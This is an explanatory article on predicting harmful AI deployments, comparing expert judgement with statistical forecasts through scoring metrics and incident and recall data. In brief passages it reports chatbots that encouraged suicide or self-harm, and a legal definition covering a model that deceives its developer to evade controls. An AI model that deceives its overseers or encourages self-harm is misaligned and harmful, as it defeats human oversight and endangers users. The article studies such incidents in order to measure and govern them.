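# Judging which AI deployments are risky: expert elicitation compared with statistical prediction

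## What it means to predict which AI deployments will cause harm

Anyone responsible for many AI systems, such as a regulator, a hospital group or a company, has too few inspectors to examine every deployment closely, so they need to predict which ones will cause harm to decide which to inspect first. A deployment is an AI system used in a particular setting, by particular people, for a particular purpose, so the same chatbot in a pharmacy and in a call centre counts as two deployments. The harm being predicted is a defined event that can be dated, such as a recall, an injury or a withdrawal from use.

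There are two broad ways to forecast whether an AI deployment will cause harm. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule or a fitted model turns the recorded features of a deployment into a forecast. In expert judgement, a knowledgeable person forms the forecast in their head, regardless of what data they have seen. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly on questions about people, such as which prisoners will break parole, which patients will recover, and which students will get good grades. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the comparison its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. His way of setting up the problem applies to AI deployments, though the results from those other fields may not.

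### An invented example

Imagine a hospital group that runs 100 AI tools, including scan readers, triage models and note-takers. Over the next two years, it will withdraw 5 of them because they harmed patients. Nobody knows which 5, and the safety team has time to inspect only 15. For simplicity, assume that the team ranks the tools by risk today and that neither the ranking nor the inspections change how the tools run.

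If the team chose its 15 tools at random, it would find 0.75 harmful tools on average, and it would miss all five about 44% of the time. With a perfect ranking, it would find all five and have ten inspections left. A prediction method can do no better than the perfect ranking, and it is worth using only if it improves on random selection by enough to justify the effort.

Predicting which AI deployments will cause harm is the kind of task Meehl had in mind. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) lists the conditions: a short list of possible outcomes (here, withdrawn or not), machine-readable data, and predictions scored on average over many cases. The last condition matters more than it seems to, because a safety officer who spots one dangerous scan reader has done something valuable, but that one success cannot show whether her method would find the others.

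### Where the information comes from, and how it turns into a forecast

Meehl separated the source of information from the way it is combined, two things people tend to confuse. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of combining information. In the informal way, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the formal way, the conclusion comes from an equation, a table or some other explicit procedure, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, say explicitly that the contrast is about how data are combined, whatever their source, so a formula can use interview notes and a person can make an informal judgment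 from a spreadsheet.

Crossing source with combination gives four cases. At the hospital group they might look like this:

| Source | A formula combines the information | A person combines it in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A scoring rule adds up logged faults, patient volume and months since the last update | A safety officer reads the same log and ranks the tools |
| People | Nurses and engineers rate each tool on fixed questions, and a rule adds up their ratings | The safety officer interviews the nurses and engineers, then ranks the tools |

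The formula that runs on human ratings is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it resembles expert opinion even though it works like a statistical method. Grove and Meehl describe an early example, a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 variables ranged from the duration of the psychosis to highly interpretive judgements, such as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Wittman set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies, and did not fit them to the patients at hand. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the comparison favoured the staff, because a staff meeting also decided how well each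 patient had done.

In a 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes and colleagues summarise, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and for overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined their nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a similar case from Meehl's book. A crude index built from three skilled case readers' ratings correlated 0.52 with the outcome in 47 new cases, while the same readers' overall predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

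These are small, old studies from medicine and casework, and the people retelling them were arguing for formulas. Still, the pathologists had noticed things that mattered, then lost that information when they combined their observations into an overall judgment. A poor ranking from the safety officer would not show that the nurses and engineers know nothing worth collecting, though the hospital group could easily read it that way.

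It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit an expert's judgement for an advantage that came from her information. Suppose the safety officer visits every ward and ranks the tools more accurately than a formula that had only the fault log. Her judgement may be better than the formula's arithmetic, or she may just have had more information, and the formula might have done better than her if someone had coded her observations and included them. To compare ways of combining information, Dawes and colleagues therefore recommend giving both sides the same information wherever possible. A hospital that only wants the best list of 15 has less reason to care about this distinction, but it will still want to know whether to keep the ward visits, the officer's final say, or both.

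The line between the two stages is blurry. Dawes and colleagues concede that a person has already interpreted nearly every input to a formula, and that it is hard to say where coding ends and integration begins. Whether the vendor has answered our last three fault reports is plainly an input. A rating from 1 to 5 of how risky the tool feels is already a forecast, even if it is used as an input, and a formula that relies mostly on that rating is essentially expert judgement expressed as a number.

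### Scoring a forecast

Any score starts from the base rate, the share of comparable deployments that suffer the harm event in a given period. For the hospital group, it is 5/100, or 5% over two years. The figure has to include the period and, ideally, exposure, the amount of use over which harm could occur, because a tool that reads 40,000 scans a year has more chances to hurt somebody than one that reads 40.

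Accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions, is the most familiar score, but it is nearly worthless when the base rate is low. The forecast "no tool will fail" is correct for 95 of the 100 tools, so it is 95% accurate, but it identifies none of the five harmful ones and gives the team no reason to inspect one tool before another. Suppose the team instead flags 15 tools and 3 of them turn out to be harmful. It is correct for those 3 and for 83 of the 85 tools it left alone, so its accuracy is 86%. The score is lower even though the team found three harmful tools, because accuracy counts a wasted inspection and a missed harm as equal errors, and the 12 wasted inspections outweigh the 3 finds.

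Recht calls the general pattern "metrical determinism", meaning that the rules of evaluation implicitly determine which procedure is best. If the hospital group paid its safety team by accuracy, the team would do best to call any tool with less than a 50% chance of withdrawal "fine". At a base rate of 5%, that is likely to include almost every tool.

The team first needs discrimination, the ability to rank deployments that cause harm above those that do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful deployment ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Medical papers often report the same quantity as the concordance statistic, as *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* notes. With 5 harmful and 95 harmless tools, there are 5 × 95 = 475 pairs. If the harmful tools rank 3rd, 7th, 12th,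 30th and 60th, the harmful tool ranks higher in 378 of those pairs, and the AUC is 378/475 ≈ 0.80. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Predicting that no tool will fail also scores 0.5, because it ties every pair and a tie counts as half.

The AUC covers the whole list, but the team will inspect only the first 15 tools. If the five harmful tools had been in places 16 to 20, the AUC would have been higher, at 400/475 = 0.84, but the inspectors would have found none of them. Anyone with a fixed number of inspections should also count how many harmful tools those inspections would catch, which is 3 out of 5 in the team's actual ranking.

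A ranking does not show how large the risk is. To estimate that, the team has to state probabilities, which can then be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the team gives a 20% probability of withdrawal to each of the first 15 tools in its ranking and 2% to each of the other 85. If 3 of the 15 are withdrawn, the observed rate is 20% and the forecast is calibrated for that group. If 2 of the 85 are withdrawn, the observed rate is 2.4%, which is close to the forecast. One more withdrawal among the 15 would raise their observed rate from 20% to 27%, so a single set of 100 tools can reveal only large miscalibration.

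A forecast can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. If the team tripled all its probabilities, to 60% and 6%, the order of the tools would not change and the AUC would stay at 0.80, but the forecast would imply about 14 withdrawals when there were 5. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality risk in Toronto, Canada* points out that the AUC does not account for calibration. A forecast of 5% for every tool would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for choosing 15 of them.

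The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to tool i, yᵢ is what happened to it, and a lower score is better. For the team's forecast, the sum is 3 × 0.8² + 12 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.98² + 83 × 0.02² = 4.35, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0435. This score is less impressive when compared with the alternatives' scores.

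| Forecast | Harmful tools in the first 15 | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every tool ("no tool will fail") | gives no order | 0.50 | 0.0500 |
| 5% for every tool (the base rate) | gives no order | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
| The team's ranking, with 20% and 2% | 3 | 0.80 | 0.0435 |
| The same ranking, with 60% and 6% | 3 | 0.80 | 0.0687 |

When harm is rare, every sensible forecast gets a small Brier score, so the score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. *Prediction of future labour market outcome*, which forecasts whether Danes on long-term sick leave will return to work, uses a null model that ignores individual information and gives everybody the base rate. The null model's expected score is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the hospital group but about 0.22 in the Danish paper's example, where 66.2% of people were working after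 a year. The team's score is only 8% better than its null model's, although the team finds four times as many harmful tools as random selection would. The overconfident version of the same ranking scores worse than the null model. Reporting the measures separately avoids much of this confusion. *External validation and comparison of clinical prediction models*, which covers kidney injury from the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, reports discrimination, calibration and the Brier score separately.

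### How much evidence there is to work with

All of these scores require outcomes, and the number available varies widely. Recht describes a spectrum from blackjack, where pure statistics can guide the player, to surgery on a condition that seems wholly new. For AI deployments, it is useful to distinguish three situations along this spectrum.

**Many comparable deployments with recorded outcomes.** If the hospital group pooled its records with others and had 2,000 tools and 100 withdrawals to study, it could fit a model to some of the tools and test it on the rest. It could ask experts to rank the same held-out tools, then compare how well the experts and the model predicted later harms. It could also measure the experts' incremental value, which is the accuracy their judgement adds to the statistical prediction. This is the strongest kind of evidence available in this field. It still assumes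 that the future will be like the past, as Recht says every actuarial method does, and that assumption is in doubt if a vendor replaces a tool's underlying model halfway through the period.

**Few outcomes but useful proxies.** With only its own 100 tools, the hospital group has too little data to fit almost any model reliably. Dawes and colleagues give the share of variation that a regression will appear to explain by chance alone as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of features and n the number of cases. With ten features and 100 tools, this is 10/99, so a model of pure noise would appear to explain about a tenth of the variation. The group could instead use a formula without fitted weights. Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas with equal or intuitively chosen weights still beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical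 outcomes from numerical predictors. The hospital group could list ten warning signs, count how many each tool shows and inspect the 15 tools with the highest counts. Somebody still has to choose the signs, and with only five withdrawals, the group has little data for correcting a bad choice.

The alternative is to predict something more common than harm, such as near misses, staff corrections or complaints. These forecasts can be scored within months, but they only show how well we can predict the proxy. We need separate evidence that the proxy tracks harm. For example, a note-taker that doctors correct constantly may be safe because they read everything it writes. The proxy also has to be recorded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.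 Automatic logs also leave gaps. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

**New kinds of harm with no outcomes.** When a kind of harm has no recorded outcomes, nobody can compute an AUC or a Brier score for it, for experts or for models. Sidhu and colleagues list forecasting novel failure modes as an open problem. The available evidence is indirect: a plausible account of how the harm would come about, results from tests before deployment, resemblance to failures of older technologies, and the forecasters' track record on questions that did resolve. Agreement among experts is also evidence, but it needs caution because people with the same training and reading can make the same mistake. Even so, people are hardest to replace in these cases. Recht reports that Meehl thought clinical expertise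 indispensable for open-ended questions and saw a role for statistics only when the possible answers formed a short list. "How could this tool hurt a patient?" is open-ended, and somebody has to answer it before anyone can rank tools by the answer.

A single deployment can involve all three situations. For the note-taker, misheard words may be common enough to count and model. The wrong doses that result from them will be rare, but doctors' corrections can serve as a proxy. If the vendor then lets the tool place orders by itself, the group has no record of what might follow.

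## Defining the harm and finding records of it

Whoever lists the outcomes used to score forecasts must decide what counts as harm and where to look for it. A bad choice on either point can spoil a comparison between experts and models.

### Wording the harm event

Suppose the hospital group asks its safety officer, "Will the triage tool cause serious harm?" Nobody could show that her answer was wrong. If a patient waits too long and dies, one person will blame the tool and another the nurse who relied on it. The question also has no end date, so a "yes" can always come true later.

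The question could be better worded as "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will any patient whom the triage tool assessed in our emergency departments die, or need unplanned intensive care, in a case where at least two of three named reviewers conclude that the tool's output contributed?" This version specifies the event, the patients covered, the severity, the period and who decides. The reviewers should not see the forecasts. The group should also agree beforehand how to treat ambiguous cases, such as whether the tool is still the same deployment after a vendor update.

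A yes-or-no question like this leaves out exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that includes it: "Among S that O, how many R per T?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. For the triage tool, the question becomes "Among patients the tool assesses, how many die or need unplanned intensive care each calendar year because of its output?" The template doesn't specify who decides, so the group would still need its reviewers.

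Counting incidents requires choosing a unit. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and the choice can greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of conversations, however, rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because two of the 2025 entries summarised problems on a very large scale.

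The group also needs a rule for cases where the facts are unclear. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents and assumed the worst case whenever they could not tell whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake. This assumption is reasonable for mapping possible harms, but using it in a forecasting test would mean counting every unresolved case as harm.

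Some laws already define the harm, but their definitions differ, so a forecaster needs to know which one applies. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

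### Where the records come from

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event fitting the definition must pass before it enters a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, write it down and disclose it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six filters, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. The cases that get through tend to be sudden, dramatic and in English. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States has a good chance of being recorded, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has very little. Li and colleagues add that harms which build up over months rarely appear, because the databases they used define an incident as a single event.

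The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions, so the reading habits of a small group affect which incidents are recorded. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of these incidents on 13 types of harm. The ratings cannot make up for incidents missing from the database, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

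The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor compiles its entries automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort clusters of articles into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents, but articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

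Mandatory reports avoid some of these problems. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA explains that companies most often learn of the crashes from data the vehicles send back, so better-connected fleets supply fuller data sooner. One crash can also produce several reports, and NHTSA warns that the total number of reports is not a meaningful safety measure.

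| Source | Who reports | What it tends to miss | Exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly from news articles | Slow, obscure or private harms | None |
| OECD monitor | Automatic search of news outlets | The same, and it splits some events into several entries | None |
| NHTSA crash reports | Named manufacturers and operators | Crashes below the reporting threshold or unknown to the company | None |
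| California collision reports | Companies that test autonomous vehicles in the state | Crashes elsewhere | Yes, miles driven |
| Reports under the EU AI Act and SB 53 | Providers and some deployers (EU), frontier developers (California) | Harms outside narrow legal definitions | Not public |
| Recalls, including those of medical devices | Manufacturers or regulators | Harm that nobody traced to the product | Rarely in the notice |

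Legal duties to report AI incidents may not help outside researchers much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that under EU rules, reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them, and that California does not require public disclosure either.

### Why exposure matters

Mengesha and colleagues also estimate that reported self-driving car crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, even though the number of crash reports in NHTSA's data rose from 537 to 1,021. The rate fell because the estimated distance driven grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly a guess, based on announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and on two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would give a 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

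For most AI deployments, exposure is much harder to estimate. Verizon's annual security reports list 117 confirmed data breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next. In both years, nearly every recorded incident at these organisations was a breach, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. Records like these don't show how often attacks succeed, so Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

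### Testing press reports against official ones

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year, which gives researchers a rare chance to check a press-based record such as the AI Incident Database against official data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from the database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22.

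The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because press reports might arrive late, the team also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a delay of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from epidemiology. These range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and a fixed rule assigns them from the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two series landed in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck, and given how often each phase occurred in each series, Abraham and colleagues put chance agreement at 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

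kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, Mengesha and colleagues had people judge whether database entries matched a written question. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for self-driving injuries and 0.68 for chatbots, but there were only three raters for the first and four for the second.

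The figure of 0.062 probably makes the press data look slightly worse than they are. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, and the rule put all of these in "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appears in the official series, so they could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance if the official phases were spread as they were over the whole period. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still weak. Abraham and colleagues also count 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, but there are only 74, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

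A bigger difficulty is that the two series cover different things. The collisions all happened in California, while the press incidents come from many places. They include one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another about Tesla's marketing. Better press coverage would therefore not remove all of the disagreement, because some of it comes from a loose definition of the harm event.

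Even so, press counts can badly mislead readers about whether a danger is growing. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between 6 and 8 a month to nearly zero. The press count rose after the suspension, though the increase could be chance, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of coverage.

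Both series count events, so they don't show whether a mile of autonomous driving became safer. Mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024, when the database recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate drifted down while the count stayed flat, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in deployment explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but a trend that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate had not changed. The calculation also divides incidents from many places by miles driven in California alone, so it doesn't give the true rate for any place.

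### Whether informed experts did better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that an automatic rule is not enough, and that a panel of people who know the industry could use the same press data well. They read the incidents themselves instead of convening a panel, left out Tesla because humans were supervising those cars, and focused on California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in the state (marked by a crash in June 2022), and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

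They made this reading after the fate of Cruise was well known. They report that their turning points match two of the most important shifts found by the statistical analysis, but they do not give the dates of those shifts or say how close a match had to be. The nearest shifts in the official series are in December 2021, six months before the Cruise crash, and August 2023, two months before its exit. About three-quarters of the months in the period lie within six months of one of the series' five shifts, so dates chosen at random would often match as well.

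Abraham and colleagues also could not have found a change in risk per mile, because they assume that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on the miles driven. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. Their findings can help a regulator who does not know which companies are operating, but not one who wants to know whose cars are more dangerous.

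The human readers and the rule also had different information. The readers used filtered incidents and the text of the articles, while the rule had only unfiltered monthly counts. A rule applied to the filtered incidents might have found the same turning points, so the study cannot separate the value of expertise from the value of filtering the data.

A blind test would need experts who do not know the outcome, and asking about the future is the surest way to meet that condition. Researchers could ask experts to rank the companies testing in California by collisions per million miles over the next year. Each expert would answer alone and in writing, a model would receive the same material, and the researchers would fix the scoring rule in advance. They should also include a simple benchmark, such as last year's ranking. California collects collision and mileage data from each company, so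 researchers could score the answers, although with so few companies it would take several years to learn much. The test would also come closer to a regulator's task of comparing deployments.

### A case with no official record

Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for exposure. They added up the stars users had given each project, halving the weight of a star every 24 months, and adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted risk was low for 60 months, then jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43, a change the team calls irreversible.

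Abraham and colleagues found the same two-stage pattern when they varied the settings, and they take this as grounds for using the signal as a diagnostic input. But stars measure interest in a tool, which may have little to do with how many people use it to commit fraud, and varying the settings can't fix that. Their explanation for the jump is also shaky. They link it to the release of tools including Roop, but write in the appendix that Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023. In a more detailed breakdown, the last eight months averaged 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, but the adjusted risk was back near its average because the number of stars had grown so much. They leave open whether the risk really fell or the number of stars just grew faster than the number of incidents.

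### What a poor outcome measure does to both sides

If the recorded outcome is really publicity, a model fitted to it will predict publicity. It will give high scores to famous vendors and consumer products because journalists write about them. Scoring experts against the same records has a similar problem, because those who can guess what will make the news will do better than those who know where people are getting hurt.

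To see how large the effect can be, suppose a regulator oversees 2,000 deployments, 200 of them well known. The obscure ones are twice as likely to cause harm, but the press reports only 5% of their harmful cases, compared with 60% for the well-known ones.

| | Well-known deployments | Obscure deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 1,800 |
| Actually harmful | 10 (5%) | 180 (10%) |
| Harmful and reported in the press | 6 (3%) | 9 (0.5%) |

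A model fitted to press reports would rank the well-known deployments as riskiest, while an expert who understood the true risks would rank the obscure ones as riskiest. Scored against press reports, the model would have an AUC of 0.65 and the expert 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Scored against the actual harms, the model would have 0.47 and the expert 0.53. If the regulator relied on the press-report scores, it would dismiss the expert and send its inspectors to the well-known deployments, which are safer.

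Publicity and incident counts can also increase each other. Abraham and colleagues recount that a 2026 blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and that four days later *The Guardian* reported industrial-scale fraud as the finding of a study. Such headlines can lead volunteers to look for more cases, which raises the count again.

The most direct remedy is to choose some deployments at random and investigate them thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. In the example, a random sample of 200 would contain about 19 harmful deployments, of which the press would have reported only one or two. The regulator could score both the model and the experts on that sample, and compare the sample with press reports to estimate how many harms go unreported. It would need to leave the sampled deployments running where that is safe, because if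 somebody switches a system off early, the regulator can't learn whether it would have caused harm.

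## Building a statistical baseline from observable features

Once the hospital group has defined a harm event and found some record of it, it can start forecasting. The simplest statistical prediction gives every tool the base rate of a comparison group. More complex methods add last year's result, a checklist of warning signs, or a model with fitted weights. A more complex method is worth using only if it beats the simpler ones on cases not used to build it, and published work on AI rarely includes that test.

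Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and a database of recalls.

### The base rate of a comparison group

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 43 recalled devices among the 903 that the FDA had listed by August 2024, or 4.8%. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices checked three months later and reports recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. Because both teams started from the same FDA list, their studies don't independently confirm each other, and the difference between their rates probably comes mostly from how they matched devices to recall notices.

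Neither percentage is a usable forecast yet, because each mixes devices on sale for decades with devices on sale for weeks. Lee and colleagues also estimate that 96.6% of devices go without a recall for the first year after clearance, 93.5% for three years and 91.8% for five. The risk is therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two, and about 0.9% a year in the two after that. A hospital that used 6.3% as a newly cleared device's first-year risk would be using nearly twice the base rate.

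The comparison group also has to be chosen without looking at the outcome. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counts 43,100 recalls for 167,864 ordinary devices, or 0.26 per device, and 9,639 recalls for 3,071 "software-related" devices, or 3.1 per device. The software rate is twelve times as high, but it can't serve as a base rate because the team found many of these devices by searching recall notices for the word "software". A device whose software never failed was therefore less likely to enter the group. This selection method is acceptable for comparing the causes of recalls, which was the study's purpose.

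A narrower group resembles the device in question more closely but contains fewer cases. In Ren and colleagues' data, 30 of 692 radiology devices had recalls (4.3%), compared with 3 of 17 haematology devices (18%). The 95% interval for haematology runs from about 4% to 43%. A regulator assessing a new blood analyser therefore learns little from the haematology devices, and would do better to start with an estimate near 5% and raise it somewhat.

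### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If the comparison group has no recorded harm, its base rate is zero, which is a poor forecast for the next deployment. The group can still put an upper bound on the risk. If each of n deployments independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

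(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If twenty note-takers go a year without harming anyone, the upper bound on the yearly rate of harm is 3/20, or 15%. This is reassuring only if the group had feared a higher rate. The bound becomes much more useful with large numbers. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for 100,000 chatbot replies, where a true rate of 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one bad reply.

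The bound depends on whether n counts tools or notes. If the 20 note-taking tools wrote 60,000 notes between them, the bound per note is 3/60,000, or 0.005%, but only if the notes are independent. A faulty tool can spoil thousands of notes, so the bound for a new tool is still 3/20, or 15%.

The formula also assumes that staff notice every harm. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a larger allowance in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The resulting threshold was about 20/n, nearly seven times the simple bound.

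### No-change and trend rules

When a deployment or a type of failure has a history, the simplest forecast is that next period's rate will equal last period's. A trend rule instead assumes that the latest change in the rate will continue.

Williams and colleagues measured how often four successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model produced nine kinds of disallowed content. Their figures allow a small comparison of the two rules. The rate of hateful content was 38.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and 17.8 for GPT-5.2. For the next version, GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast is 17.8, and the forecast that assumes another fall of the same proportion is 17.8 × 17.8/38.0 = 8.3. The observed rate was 39.0. No-change came closer for seven of the nine kinds of content, including this one. A rise or fall continued in the next version in only 7 of 18 cases, two for each kind of content.

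Four versions from one company are too few to show that trend rules predict poorly in general, and a longer series would support a better rule. Still, repeating the last figure is harder to beat than it looks, for both people and models, and the comparison is easy to make.

### Counting warning signs

A new device has no history of its own, so a forecast that distinguishes it from other new devices has to use its features. The simplest option is a checklist that weights all warning signs equally, an approach Dawes defended in 1979.

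Crude weights work because formulas that agree on the direction of each feature tend to produce similar rankings. Suppose k features are independent and on the same scale, and the best possible weights are w₁ to wₖ. The correlation between the plain sum and the best formula is then:

r = Σw / (√k × √Σw²)

Suppose three uncorrelated, standardized features have ideal weights of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation r between their plain sum and their ideally weighted sum is 6/(√3 × √14) = 0.93. If the ideally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.40 with harm, the plain sum would have one of 0.37. The loss is even smaller if the features overlap, with r rising to 0.98 when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In practice nobody knows the ideal weights, and weights estimated from a few dozen harm events can easily be further from the ideal than equal weights are.

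The same formula shows when a checklist fails. With ideal weights of 10, 1 and 1, r drops to 0.69, because the two weak signs dilute the strong one. With ideal weights of 1, 2 and −3, r is zero, because the third sign indicates a safer device but the checklist counts it as a danger.

It is easy to misjudge whether a feature indicates higher or lower risk. The FDA lets makers of some devices report malfunctions in periodic summaries instead of one by one. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 6.7% of the devices eligible for summary reporting and only 1.7% of the ineligible ones. A sensible person might have guessed the reverse, since the FDA wants malfunctions of ineligible devices reported individually.

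A short checklist might use two signs that anyone could check on the day of authorisation: the device includes hardware as well as software, and its public FDA file reports no clinical study, either because it states that there was none or because it leaves the point open. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data that Ren and colleagues used, gives the counts for each sign separately. Devices without a reported study make up 44% of all devices (398 of 903) and 70% of recalled ones (30 of 43). Devices with hardware make up 26% of all devices and 67% of recalled ones.

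Their table doesn't show how often the two signs occur together. If they were independent of each other, both among recalled devices and among the rest, the checklist would divide the devices like this:

| Signs present | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 20 | 18% |
| One | 417 | 19 | 4% |
| Neither | 376 | 4 | 1% |

The AUC would be about 0.75, which is respectable for such a simple rule. That figure is probably too high, because the example uses signs already known to be more common among recalled devices. A fair test would choose the signs now and measure how well they predict later recalls.

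Safety reports look more powerful than either sign. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. The 77 devices with an entry in either source were 8.5% of all devices but 49% of the recalled ones (21 of 43). Suppose a regulator could inspect exactly 77 devices:

| How the regulator chooses 77 devices | Recalled devices it would find, on average |
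|---|---|
| At random | 3.7 |
| At random from those without a reported clinical study | 5.8 |
| At random from those with hardware | 9.3 |
| At random from those with both signs (estimate above) | 14 |
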